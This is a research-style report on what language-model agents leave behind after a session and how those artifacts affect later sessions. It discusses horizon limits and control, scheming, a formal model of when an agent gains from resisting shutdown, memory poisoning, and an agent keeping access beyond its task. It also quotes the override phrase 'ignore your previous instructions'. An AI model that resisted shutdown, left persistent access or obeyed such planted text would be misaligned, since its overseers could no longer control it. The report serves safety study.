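# What language-model agents leave behind: artifacts that outlast a session and affect later ones

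## Sessions, episodes and what can outlast them

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as writing software, handling customer-support cases or managing calendars. An agent usually works in sessions. In each session, it receives a task, works on it for some minutes or hours, and stops. Much of what it makes remains after the session, such as a file on a disk, an email in somebody's inbox, or a saved note that is included in the next session's instructions. In this report, an artifact is anything an agent creates or changes in a session that still exists after the session ends.

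Artifacts matter for AI safety because some proposals for controlling agents work by restricting time, such as how far ahead an agent plans or how long it may run. These restrictions apply to the agent. Whether they also limit what the agent leaves behind may depend on the kind of artifact.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, feeds it text, runs the tool calls it outputs and stores the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the machine, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call,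 the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message and no tool call.

Codex resends the whole history with every query. So even within a session, the agent seems continuous because software stores a growing text and supplies it again at each step.

That text cannot grow forever. Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can read at one time, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces the long history with a short summary so that work can continue in a fresh window. The summary usually leaves something out. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation.

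In this report, a session is one run of an agent, from its starting prompt to its stop, and it can span several context windows. Others use the word differently. In Claude Code, a session is a conversation that the user can close and later resume. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service, uses the word for the log of everything that happened. Engineers keep this log outside the harness so that a new harness can carry on after a crash. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, defines a session by the boundaries that the user interface sets. Under that definition, one session may contain several attempts at a task, or none, and a single attempt may run across several sessions.

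The closing message is often the least important thing a session produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is frequently the code it has written or edited on the user's machine.

### The assumption that everything resets

Designers commonly assume that an agent returns to its starting state when a session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls this the episodic contract. Under this contract, the agent takes a task, acts, returns a result and discards whatever it learned.

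Assuming that an agent forgets everything between sessions makes safety reasoning much easier because a designer has less to check. If the current prompt contains nothing malicious and the current tool calls have permission, the agent is behaving well, and the designer doesn't need to examine earlier sessions. The assumption also rules out whole classes of failure, since an agent that forgets everything cannot act on a permission that expired yesterday or carry one customer's details into another customer's session. Ding and colleagues say that such an agent satisfies the rules for handling stored information "vacuously", because it has none to mishandle.

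Some companies sell session resets as a product. *Use isolated sessions for agents*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes giving each session its own small virtual machine, then destroying the machine and wiping its memory when the session ends. AWS says this prevents one session from contaminating another. But the wipe removes only what was on the machine, so it doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent. Claude Code has a similar limit. It takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that a user can reverse the edit, but Anthropic cautions that snapshots don't cover actions on remote databases or live deployments.

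Many products deliberately carry information from one session to the next, because an agent that remembers is more useful. Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context window, then loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a notes file. According to Anthropic's glossary, the model wrote these notes for itself in earlier sessions.

Ding and colleagues argue that this kind of persistence breaks the episodic contract, and that continuous running has little to do with it. They call an agent "always-on" if it keeps an identity across sessions, has its own stored information that it can change, and uses that information in later actions. Such an agent might run continuously, start on a schedule, or start only when a user calls it. An agent that works on a single task for ten hours and then loses everything is still episodic. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026)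 make nearly the same distinction between a long task, which has one objective and ends with it, and a long-lived setting, in which files, preferences and procedures from one task affect the next.

Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* explains that an agent on the company's platform may exist for months while using no computing power most of the time. Its database and schedule stay in storage. A web request, an alarm or an incoming email wakes the agent, which handles the event and goes dormant again after about two idle minutes. Timers held only in working memory are then lost, but scheduled tasks written to the database survive.

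Ding and colleagues describe several problems that arise when an agent's past affects its later behavior. A stored credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to lapse. An agent can repeat a once-successful procedure in a situation it no longer fits. An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory during an ordinary interaction, and the text can take effect long after the attacker has gone. Filtering the current prompt does not prevent this, because the planted text is already in memory.

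They also consider an objection: most of what agents store is disposable, and many agents serve one trusted user, so elaborate controls may not be worth the cost. Their answer is conditional. Where stored information really is short-lived, their recommendations do not apply; where it lasts and has consequences, leaving it without controls is a choice that needs defending. That seems right, and it fits another point of theirs, that information nobody ever reads again is inert. (The survey also finds far more research on storing information than on undoing the damage it does.)

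Their definition is narrower than the subject here in one respect, because it covers only agents that read their own stored state. An artifact can have an effect even if the agent that produced it never reads it. A different company's agent may run the script, or a person may act on the email, when the agent that produced it no longer exists.

### Sessions and incentivized episodes

A session describes how people run an agent. It is different from how far ahead training pushes a model to look, but the two are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "episode" for both.

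*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes the incentivized episode from the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actually punishes a model for ignoring the results. A consequence that arrives too late to influence any update to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, lies outside it. A training run from January 1 to July 1 therefore has an incentivized episode of at most six months, and possibly only a few minutes. The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, and a session is an episode in this sense.

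Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a small game in which each day represents a session. Each day, an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the agent that runs the next day. An agent that always gives will collect 10 a day, while one that always takes will collect 1. On any given day, though, taking is better by 1, because that day's choice can't affect whether the previous day's gift arrived. If training optimizes only for reward within a day, the agent should learn to take.

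Krueger and colleagues tried this on simple agents in 2020, with sessions of one day, and the result depended on the training algorithm. With a basic policy-gradient method, which reinforces the actions that earned more within the day, agents learned to take. With Q-learning, under some settings, they learned to give almost 90 percent of the time, even though the researchers had set the algorithm to ignore future days. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that this happens because Q-learning tracks the average reward that has accompanied each action. An agent that gives often also often starts the day with a gift from the day before, so the algorithm credits giving with reward that the earlier gift produced, and the agent's incentives extend beyond a single session.

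The game is also a simple model of this report's subject, because one session leaves the 10 units for the next. Selection among agents can lead to the same result. Suppose developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to prepare for the last would have an advantage, however the developers defined an episode. Carlsmith expects this kind of outer selection to be weaker, in many cases, than direct updates to a model's weights. He advises inspecting the details of the training process and running experiments, because the length of a session does not settle the question.

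### Three things a horizon limit can bound

Designers who want to limit an agent's horizon may mean its goals, what training rewards, or how long it can act, and limiting one of these does not limit the others.

An agent's goals can be limited so that it is indifferent to anything after a set point in time. AI safety writers call such an agent myopic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one that keeps acting forever but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never starts a project whose benefits arrive after those steps, such as building up a capability for later use.

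Limiting rewards to a shorter period shortens the incentivized episode and is meant to produce short-term goals, but it may not. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn to want coins within those ten minutes or over all time, and the two goals might score equally well. Training does discourage the longer-term goal whenever pursuing it means collecting fewer coins now. Developers can strengthen this effect by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalizing it for accepting. This works best early in training, because a model that already understands how its training works might decline the trade for strategic reasons and keep its long-term goal. Carlsmith still lists training on shorter tasks among the fairly simple ways to reduce the risk.

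A time limit stops an agent regardless of its goals, but it doesn't change those goals. AWS, for example, ends a session after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) distinguishes between limits set by the context window of one model call, the lifetime of a process or session, and the interval at which the responsible human checks in. An agent that must stop after eight hours but has goals for next year has, if anything, more reason to leave something behind.

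The reasons for wanting such limits mostly concern power. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), suggests that a myopic agent is more likely than one with long-term aims to give up power when it has finished using it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has no reason to prevent a human veto if its planning horizon is shorter than the time its goal takes, because it never counts a possible veto as a loss.

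*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calculates when an agent gains from resisting shutdown, using a simple model in which the agent's goals conflict with those of its overseers. The result depends on the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The agent gains from resisting only if its discount factor is above a threshold. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step and no penalty for resisting, the threshold is about 0.91, and it rises as the penalty grows. At 0.91, a reward ten steps away keeps roughly 39 percent of its value, but one fifty steps away keeps less than 1 percent. In this model, an agent would therefore have to be quite short-sighted to have no incentive to resist.

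That is hard to reconcile with what customers want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects demand for agents that pursue long-term objectives, such as running a factory. It also notes that training on tasks with many sequential steps may produce long-term goals by default.

### The kinds of artifact

The table sorts artifacts by where they are stored and by their trigger, the event that makes an artifact take effect. A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that an agent can load and reuse on later tasks. A handoff is text that lets an agent continue the same task in a later context window or session. The kinds overlap, since a skill is usually also a file. A single session can easily leave behind four or five kinds.

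| Kind | Where it lives | What triggers it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | A disk, a shared code repository, a live website | A person or an agent opens the file, or a computer runs the code | A corrected tax calculation that an online shop uses at every later checkout |
| Memories | A notes file or database that the harness reads | The harness loads the notes at the start of a session, or a search retrieves them | A note that a customer prefers morning deliveries |
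| Skills | A folder of instructions and scripts | A new task matches the skill's description, or a user calls it by name | A procedure for filing the monthly expense report |
| Handoffs | A summary in the next context window, or a progress file | The next window or session opens with the text | A list of the tests that still fail and the fixes already tried |
| Scheduled jobs and running processes | A scheduler's records, or the memory of a computer that is still on | A clock or an incoming event; a running process needs no new trigger | A check of flight prices every morning at nine |
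| Accounts and money | The systems of a bank, a shop or an online service | A login, a payment or a renewal date | A storage subscription that renews each month |
| Messages | Inboxes, chat channels, support tickets | A person or another agent reads the message | An email that promises a refund by Friday |
| Trained models | Files of weights on a server | A program loads the weights and gives the model an input | A small model that sorts support mail by urgency |

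## When something left behind keeps optimizing

Most of the artifacts in the table above do the same thing every time. The corrected tax calculation, for example, gives the same answer for the same basket in March as in January. But an agent could also leave the shop a program that tries a different price each week and favors the most profitable one. That program would keep finding better prices after the agent had stopped. Distinguishing artifacts that keep optimizing from those that merely persist requires a definition of optimization. Researchers have published several definitions, which classify some ordinary objects differently.

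### What counts as optimization

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through options, such as possible plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, an ordinary image classifier just applies weights that training found by searching for ones that produced few errors.

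An object that people optimized for one goal may itself optimize for a different one, or for none. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze with blue doors. A similar mismatch can arise when an agent leaves a program behind, because the program will optimize whatever score the agent wrote into it, even if that score is a poor stand-in for what the user wanted.

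This definition's weak point is that it relies on search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. In his reply, *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that they cover only one of two things people mean by optimization. In selection, a process tries many options, scores them and keeps the best. In control, a system gets one attempt and corrects its course as it goes. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path and may steer by formula, without comparing alternatives. Thermostats and plants are controllers too. Demski thinks a powerful controller could cause serious harm with no search inside it, but he doesn't draw a precise boundary between selection and control, and he ends the essay "somewhat confused" about the distinction.

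Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by how the whole system behaves, regardless of its internal workings. Such a system moves toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint's example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to shrink (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A building site with workers on it also qualifies, because the workers will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A capped bottle of water does not qualify, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

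Under this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system. Flint accepts that and treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system a stronger optimizer. A bigger difficulty for this report is that we can't always use the definition to identify which part of a system does the optimizing. A person trying to make money needs a liver, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer. Like the liver, an artifact such as a note or a script is part of a larger system, in this case one that includes agents and people.

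One of Flint's measures, retargetability, still helps. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells in the robot could make it push the ball uphill, but no tiny change will redirect a ball that is rolling on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects, and proposes an experiment to test for this. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse that stands on ice in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75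 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left only 30 percent. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will switch to going left. The switch is evidence that it had been going right because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process pass when considered together. The same is generally true of a trained model whose weights no longer change. The result therefore depends on where an analyst draws the system's boundary and, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, on which variables the analyst includes. Similarly, a fixed script may fail the test on its own but pass when considered together with the agent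 sessions that revise it.

Each of these definitions suits some artifacts, but none settles every case. For code, search is the easiest thing to check, because an auditor can look for a list of options and a score. A trained model is harder to read, so it makes more sense to change the effects of its outputs and see whether its behavior adapts. Flint's approach fits cases where improvement comes from many artifacts and sessions together.

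### Three ways optimization reaches later sessions

The pricing program can search without another agent session because it has options, a score and a way to act on the score. How long it keeps optimizing depends on its code. If it tests five prices for a week each and then settles on the best, it becomes a fixed rule after the fifth week. If it never stops testing, it is solving what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. *Selection vs Control* treats this as a borderline case because the program compares options, as in selection, but every trial has real consequences, as in control, since a bad price loses sales.

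Other artifacts don't search for anything themselves, but they steer a later session that does. A note that a database is slow on Mondays gives the next agent a shorter list of possible faults to check. A note that the customer cares only about speed has a larger effect because it changes what the next agent is searching for. Like the memory cells in Flint's robot, such a note does nothing by itself, but a small edit to it can redirect a capable system. The effect also depends on which model reads the note. The same note might affect a weak model very little but greatly affect a stronger one that replaces it a year later.

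Optimization can also build up when results determine which artifacts survive. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a general rule for agents that revise themselves between tasks. They describe an agent by the components that can change, θ = (M, mem, T, W), which stand for its language model, memory, tools and workflow. On task i, the agent produces a trajectory τᵢ, the sequence of situations it met and actions it took. It then receives feedback rᵢ, either from its environment or from an internal measure such as its own critique. An update function f produces the components for the next task:

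θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The update function f might add a memory, replace a tool or retrain the model. Designers try to choose the f that gives the highest total utility over the series of tasks, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ). So the agent in each session can be working only on its current task while the update function optimizes results across hundreds of tasks.

Shao and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings. Later sessions read those memories and start offering refunds that nobody requested. No session has to plan this for it to happen. (Their experiments found unwanted changes through all four components.)

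Demski points out that a filter applied once can optimize only a little, while natural selection achieves far more by filtering repeatedly. If a company deletes its unused scripts every month while agents keep writing new variants of the survivors, the scripts may become steadily better at whatever keeps them from being deleted. Nobody has to write the update function in code. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or death, that trains and constrains a faster inner one. Staff who uninstall tools that annoy them could be an outer process for an agent's tools.

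Experiments suggest that an outer process can undo the effects of short-sighted training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) added population-based training to the simple agents described earlier, which had learned not to give to the next day's agent. This method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In large populations, agents then often cooperated with their future selves, even though each learner's own training was as short-sighted as before. More frequent copying strengthened the effect.

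The advantage already described for agents that sacrifice early games to prepare for the last partly explains the cooperation. But cooperation appeared even when the outer process measured and copied agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues think selection was also responding to the correlation between giving now and having just received a gift, the same correlation that affected Q-learning.

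Moving learners among several copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another, partly prevented this. In the simple game, it brought cooperation close to its original level, although with ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had raised accuracy faster and also changed users' interests more. These systems are very small, and each agent in the game had only one adjustable number. The results therefore show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence of its strength in language-model agents.

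### Influence and incentive

An artifact has influence if later outcomes would have been different without it. It has an incentive behind it if the agent made it because of those outcomes. People easily infer one from the other, but each can occur alone.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes incentives with diagrams in which arrows run from an agent's decision to everything it affects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, the quantity the agent maximizes. Suppose a recommender maximizes clicks. The posts it recommends affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so it can gain by changing opinions. If opinions had no effect on clicks, the recommender might still change them, but only as a side effect.

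That analysis concerns what an ideal agent would gain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for what a particular agent intended. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it if that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway. But he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

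The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and any resistance to being switched off on the way is intended too. An agent could therefore intentionally leave an artifact because it helps with something else, without valuing the artifact itself. The intended outcome also doesn't have to fall within what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. If a user asks an agent to prepare something for next year, the agent may do so for the sake of next year's results, even though its training never rewarded results that distant.

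Agents probably often influence later agents through what they leave behind, even when they have no incentive to do so. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) presents evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent's surroundings can serve as external memory, although the agents in the study did not create that memory intentionally. Similarly, a coding agent might leave behind an error log that a later agent uses to find a fault. The paper leaves open whether agents can learn to make useful artifacts on purpose.

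Conversely, an agent can intend an outcome that never happens. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates to save a patient who then dies. Likewise, an agent could write careful instructions for its successor in a folder that no harness ever loads. The instructions would have no effect on later work, but an investigator might want to know about them because they would be evidence of the agent's aims.

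Designers sometimes try to prevent an influence by removing the incentive for it, but Krueger and colleagues caution that the behavior may still occur incidentally. Removing the incentive can also be harder than it looks. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, so that changing the real user's opinions would not increase its reward. They warned that the predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues show that engineers commonly train such a model on past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people, so the recommender could still adapt to those changes.

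Selection makes it harder to say whose incentive is at work. The agent that wrote a script may have given no thought to next year, yet the script may still exist then because it produced good results. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is hidden from the individual learner but revealed to the outer process. An explanation of why an artifact exists therefore has to cover both why the agent made it and why people or software kept it.

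### One repair and six artifacts

Suppose a company's nightly sales report has been arriving late, and a manager asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds a slow step involving currency conversion, repairs it and stops. It leaves six things behind:

- a note that advises later agents to check the currency table first;
- a script that builds the report at 2 a.m. in a fixed sequence of steps;
- a script that emails the report, tries five subject lines and favors the one that most recipients open;
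- an API key, a password-like code that lets software read the sales database;
- an email that promises the manager a summary every week;
- a classifier, fine-tuned to flag sales records that look wrong.

The table grades each artifact by what triggers it, whether it searches, and any objective it contains or passes on. It uses Ward and colleagues' test for intent. An artifact is self-renewing if it stays active, or brings about its own next use, without anyone making a new decision.

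| Artifact | Trigger | Search | Objective | Intent | Self-renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | A later session loads it | None, but its reader searches | None of its own; it directs a later repair | Yes, to speed up later repairs | None; it stays until someone deletes it |
| 2 a.m. script | The clock | None | None in the code | Yes, to deliver the report on time | The schedule repeats until someone cancels it |
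| Subject-line script | Each night's report | Yes, among five lines | The share of recipients who open the email | Yes, to get more people to open it | It repeats and updates its own choice |
| API key | A program uses it to log in | None | None | Access tonight, yes; access next month, probably not | None; it works until it expires or someone cancels it |
| Promise | The manager reads it | None, but the manager may plan around it | A summary every week | Yes, to reassure the manager; the later work may be a side effect | Partial; each summary renews the expectation |
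| Classifier | A new sales record arrives | None in use; training did the searching | None explicit; training rewarded correct labels | Yes, to catch later errors | None, unless someone schedules retraining |

Only the subject-line script plainly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It also has a version of the red-door problem, because the manager wants staff to read the report but the script counts opened emails. The script might choose "Urgent: problem with your sales" even if people close the message at once. If it stops testing after five nights, it will keep using the subject line it chose. If it continues testing, it can switch when recipients learn to ignore that line, which is the kind of change Kenton and colleagues look for.

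The 2 a.m. script counts as an optimizer under some definitions but not others. If someone deletes the latest report, the next run produces another, so on Flint's account the script and its scheduler form a weak optimizing system, a little like the ball in the valley. Hubinger and colleagues would exclude the script because it doesn't compare options. On its own, it would also fail Kenton and colleagues' test, because if the company moved its database, the script would break every night until someone repaired it. If an agent were assigned to repair it, the script and agent together would adapt.

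An investigator may learn little about an agent's intent from an API key it left active after a session. If the agent wanted access only for one repair, a key that expired in an hour would have worked equally well, and the continued access is a side effect. But an agent that planned to return next month would leave the same key. To distinguish these cases, the investigator would need other evidence, such as whether the agent accepts a temporary key when someone offers it one.

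The note steers a later search by an agent, and the promise steers one by a person. The manager might schedule a Monday meeting around the weekly summary and then ask another agent to produce it. The classifier doesn't optimize anything while its weights stay fixed. But if the company retrains it each month on the mistakes that staff correct, it becomes part of an update rule like the one Shao and colleagues describe, and it can keep improving for years.

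These grades can change when a later session combines artifacts. In March, a new session might read the note, find the subject-line script and give it twenty more lines to test. It might then use the old key to fetch each recipient's region so that the script can choose a different line for each office. The key still does no searching itself, but using it gives the script far more options to search.

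## Files and code that later sessions read or run

The note from the sales-report repair can affect a session in March only if its text enters that session's context window. The scripts can affect the session when a computer runs them, even if no model reads them.

### How a file reaches the next session

Suppose a coding agent discovers that a project's tests fail unless a local database is running, and it adds a warning about this to a file. If the machine is temporary, the agent also has to save the file to the project's repository, or the file will be lost. Whether the warning gets into the next session's context window depends mostly on the file's name and folder.

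*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how files enter an agent's context. Before it first queries the model, the harness looks for rule files, which have fixed names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and inserts their full text into the prompt. If a rule file imports another file, the harness adds that file too. A rule file in a subfolder loads only when the agent opens something in that subfolder. For a skill, the harness supplies a name and description, and the agent fetches the rest if the skill looks relevant. Any other file enters the context only if the agent finds and opens it. A warning in AGENTS.md therefore reaches every later session in the project, while the same warning in setup-notes.txt reaches only sessions in which the agent opens that file. Some systems also search a database of remembered facts.

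Zhang and colleagues gave agents the same rules in different ways on nine small tasks, with four runs of each. When the rules were in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code obeyed eight of the nine in every run. When the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md, Claude Code ignored it and never obeyed three of those eight. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to September 18, 2026, so the test probably used an older version.

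### Instructions that an agent can rewrite

A rule file acts as a standing instruction because of where its text appears in the prompt. As Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Claude Code places CLAUDE.md near the start, under a notice that its contents override default behavior and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex also labels the contents of AGENTS.md as instructions. When an agent opens an ordinary file, the text arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. Otherwise, a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" could take over an agent.

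An agent can give a sentence more authority by moving it from an ordinary file into a rule file, because the next session receives it in the same form as a sentence the user wrote.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe setting up several agents in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and inviting twenty researchers to try to break them. Each agent's persona, operating instructions and user profile are in text files that OpenClaw inserts into the context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. Suppose its owner complains about one long reply, and the agent adds the line "Keep replies under 50 words" to its operating instructions. Every later conversation will start with that line, even one in which somebody wants a full report. The edit changes the agent's behavior without changing the model's weights, and the change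 lasts until someone removes the line.

These agents could have directed their own work by writing their next steps into a checklist that OpenClaw runs through every half hour, but they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models date from early 2026.

Owners can also separate records from instructions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of running three agent tools on one personal repository. The agents could add log entries freely but needed approval to change a rule file, a skill or an automated check.

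Agents already write a fair share of these files. Zarzycki examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found a main AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3 percent of them. Of the changes to these files, 24.5 percent carried a coding agent's signature. This figure is only a rough guide to how much agents write, because some tools don't leave a signature and a signature doesn't show which words the agent wrote.

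### Whether agent-written rule files help

An agent can write a project's first rule file itself. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a command usually called /init prompts the agent to inspect the project and draft guidelines.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these drafts help. The study used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real issues in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks created for the study from 12 less-known projects whose developers had supplied their own rule files. Four pairings of agent and model attempted every task once with no rule file and once with a file the agent had generated. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

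The agent-written files lowered success by an average of 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, and both differences could easily be chance. They also raised the cost of a task by 20 and 23 percent, and those increases were very unlikely to be chance. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 percent, which could also be chance, but success was significantly higher with them than with the agent-written files.

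The files affected what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. With the files, agents also ran more tests and read more of the project, which accounts for much of the cost. Most of the generated files included a project overview, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Files written by stronger models were not consistently better.

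These results cover only Python, models from around the end of 2025, and files that an agent drafts before doing any work. A file of lessons from months of mistakes might do better. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness from real-world rule files in three Python projects, but its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted test runs.

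Gloaguen and colleagues generated each file from the project as it stood, so it had no time to go out of date. Stale files can do much more damage. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects in which a written standard contradicted the existing code, for example on whether to store money as whole cents. Agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice. In a related test, they chose the better practice 100 percent of the time with a correct standard, 33 percent with only the code, and 0 percent with a standard that required the worse practice, so deleting an outdated standard would have been better than keeping it.

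Xu and Wu found much the same in 40 small projects. Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each, and 90.1 percent of their choices followed the stale rule file rather than the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal rule file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and the rewrites stopped. This supports their view that agents had followed the stale file because it was presented as an instruction. Such statements don't always work, though. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no tool obeyed a rule that the file had marked as highest priority.

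The researchers wrote the stale rules in these experiments. But a harness delivers an outdated line written by an agent in the same way, so that line would probably have a similar effect.

### Why old rules stay

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that four in ten instruction files have only one recorded modification. When people and agents keep editing a file, they mostly add to it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions across 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime.

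One might expect old instructions to go first, since they have had longer to become outdated. In fact, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why it is there. Suppose an instruction has lasted through *a* saved changes, or commits. Its chance of deletion at the next one is roughly

h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) × s(a)

where s(a) is the chance that the instruction is no longer needed, and e^(−ba) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for it. The data give b = 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every 3.1 commits. On this model, nobody ever individually deletes 74.5 percent of instructions, and the file grows steadily until somebody rewrites the whole thing.

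The repository data only show a correlation, so Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which language models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds. The set ended up 211.3 percent larger than a reference set without the use of comments, and 1.4 percent larger when the models could record in comments why they had added each instruction.

If this is right, most rule files steer later sessions, but their rules are rarely kept or removed because of their results. A useless instruction can survive because nobody dares to remove it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a policy of turning every repeatable mistake into a rule or an automated check, and the main rule file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. Replaying five old mistakes on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced four completed tasks. In three of those, the mistake didn't recur even without its fix, but each condition had only three runs, so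 it might still happen occasionally.

A company could select rules by their results. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model writes variants of a rule file, an agent attempts coding tasks with each one, and the system keeps the variants with the best scores and repeats the cycle. The score favors short code, with a penalty if fewer solutions pass their tests than with no rules. In one setup, the winning rules cut code length by more than 60 percent without lowering the pass rate.

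Like the update rule that Shao and colleagues describe, these rule files carry the effects of optimization into later sessions, including the effects of anything the score fails to measure. For example, code that handles a rare error adds length, and if no test covers that error, keeping a rule that calls for such code does not improve the score.

### Code that runs without being read

If an agent sets a program's default time zone to London, every later run will use London time unless someone overrides it, including runs by people and agents who have never opened the file. An agent that later adds a calendar to the program may build on London time without noticing that an earlier session chose it.

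Tests constrain later work more directly. A test runs code and compares the result with an expected answer, and many projects reject changes that fail a test. A test left by one session can therefore limit what later sessions can finish.

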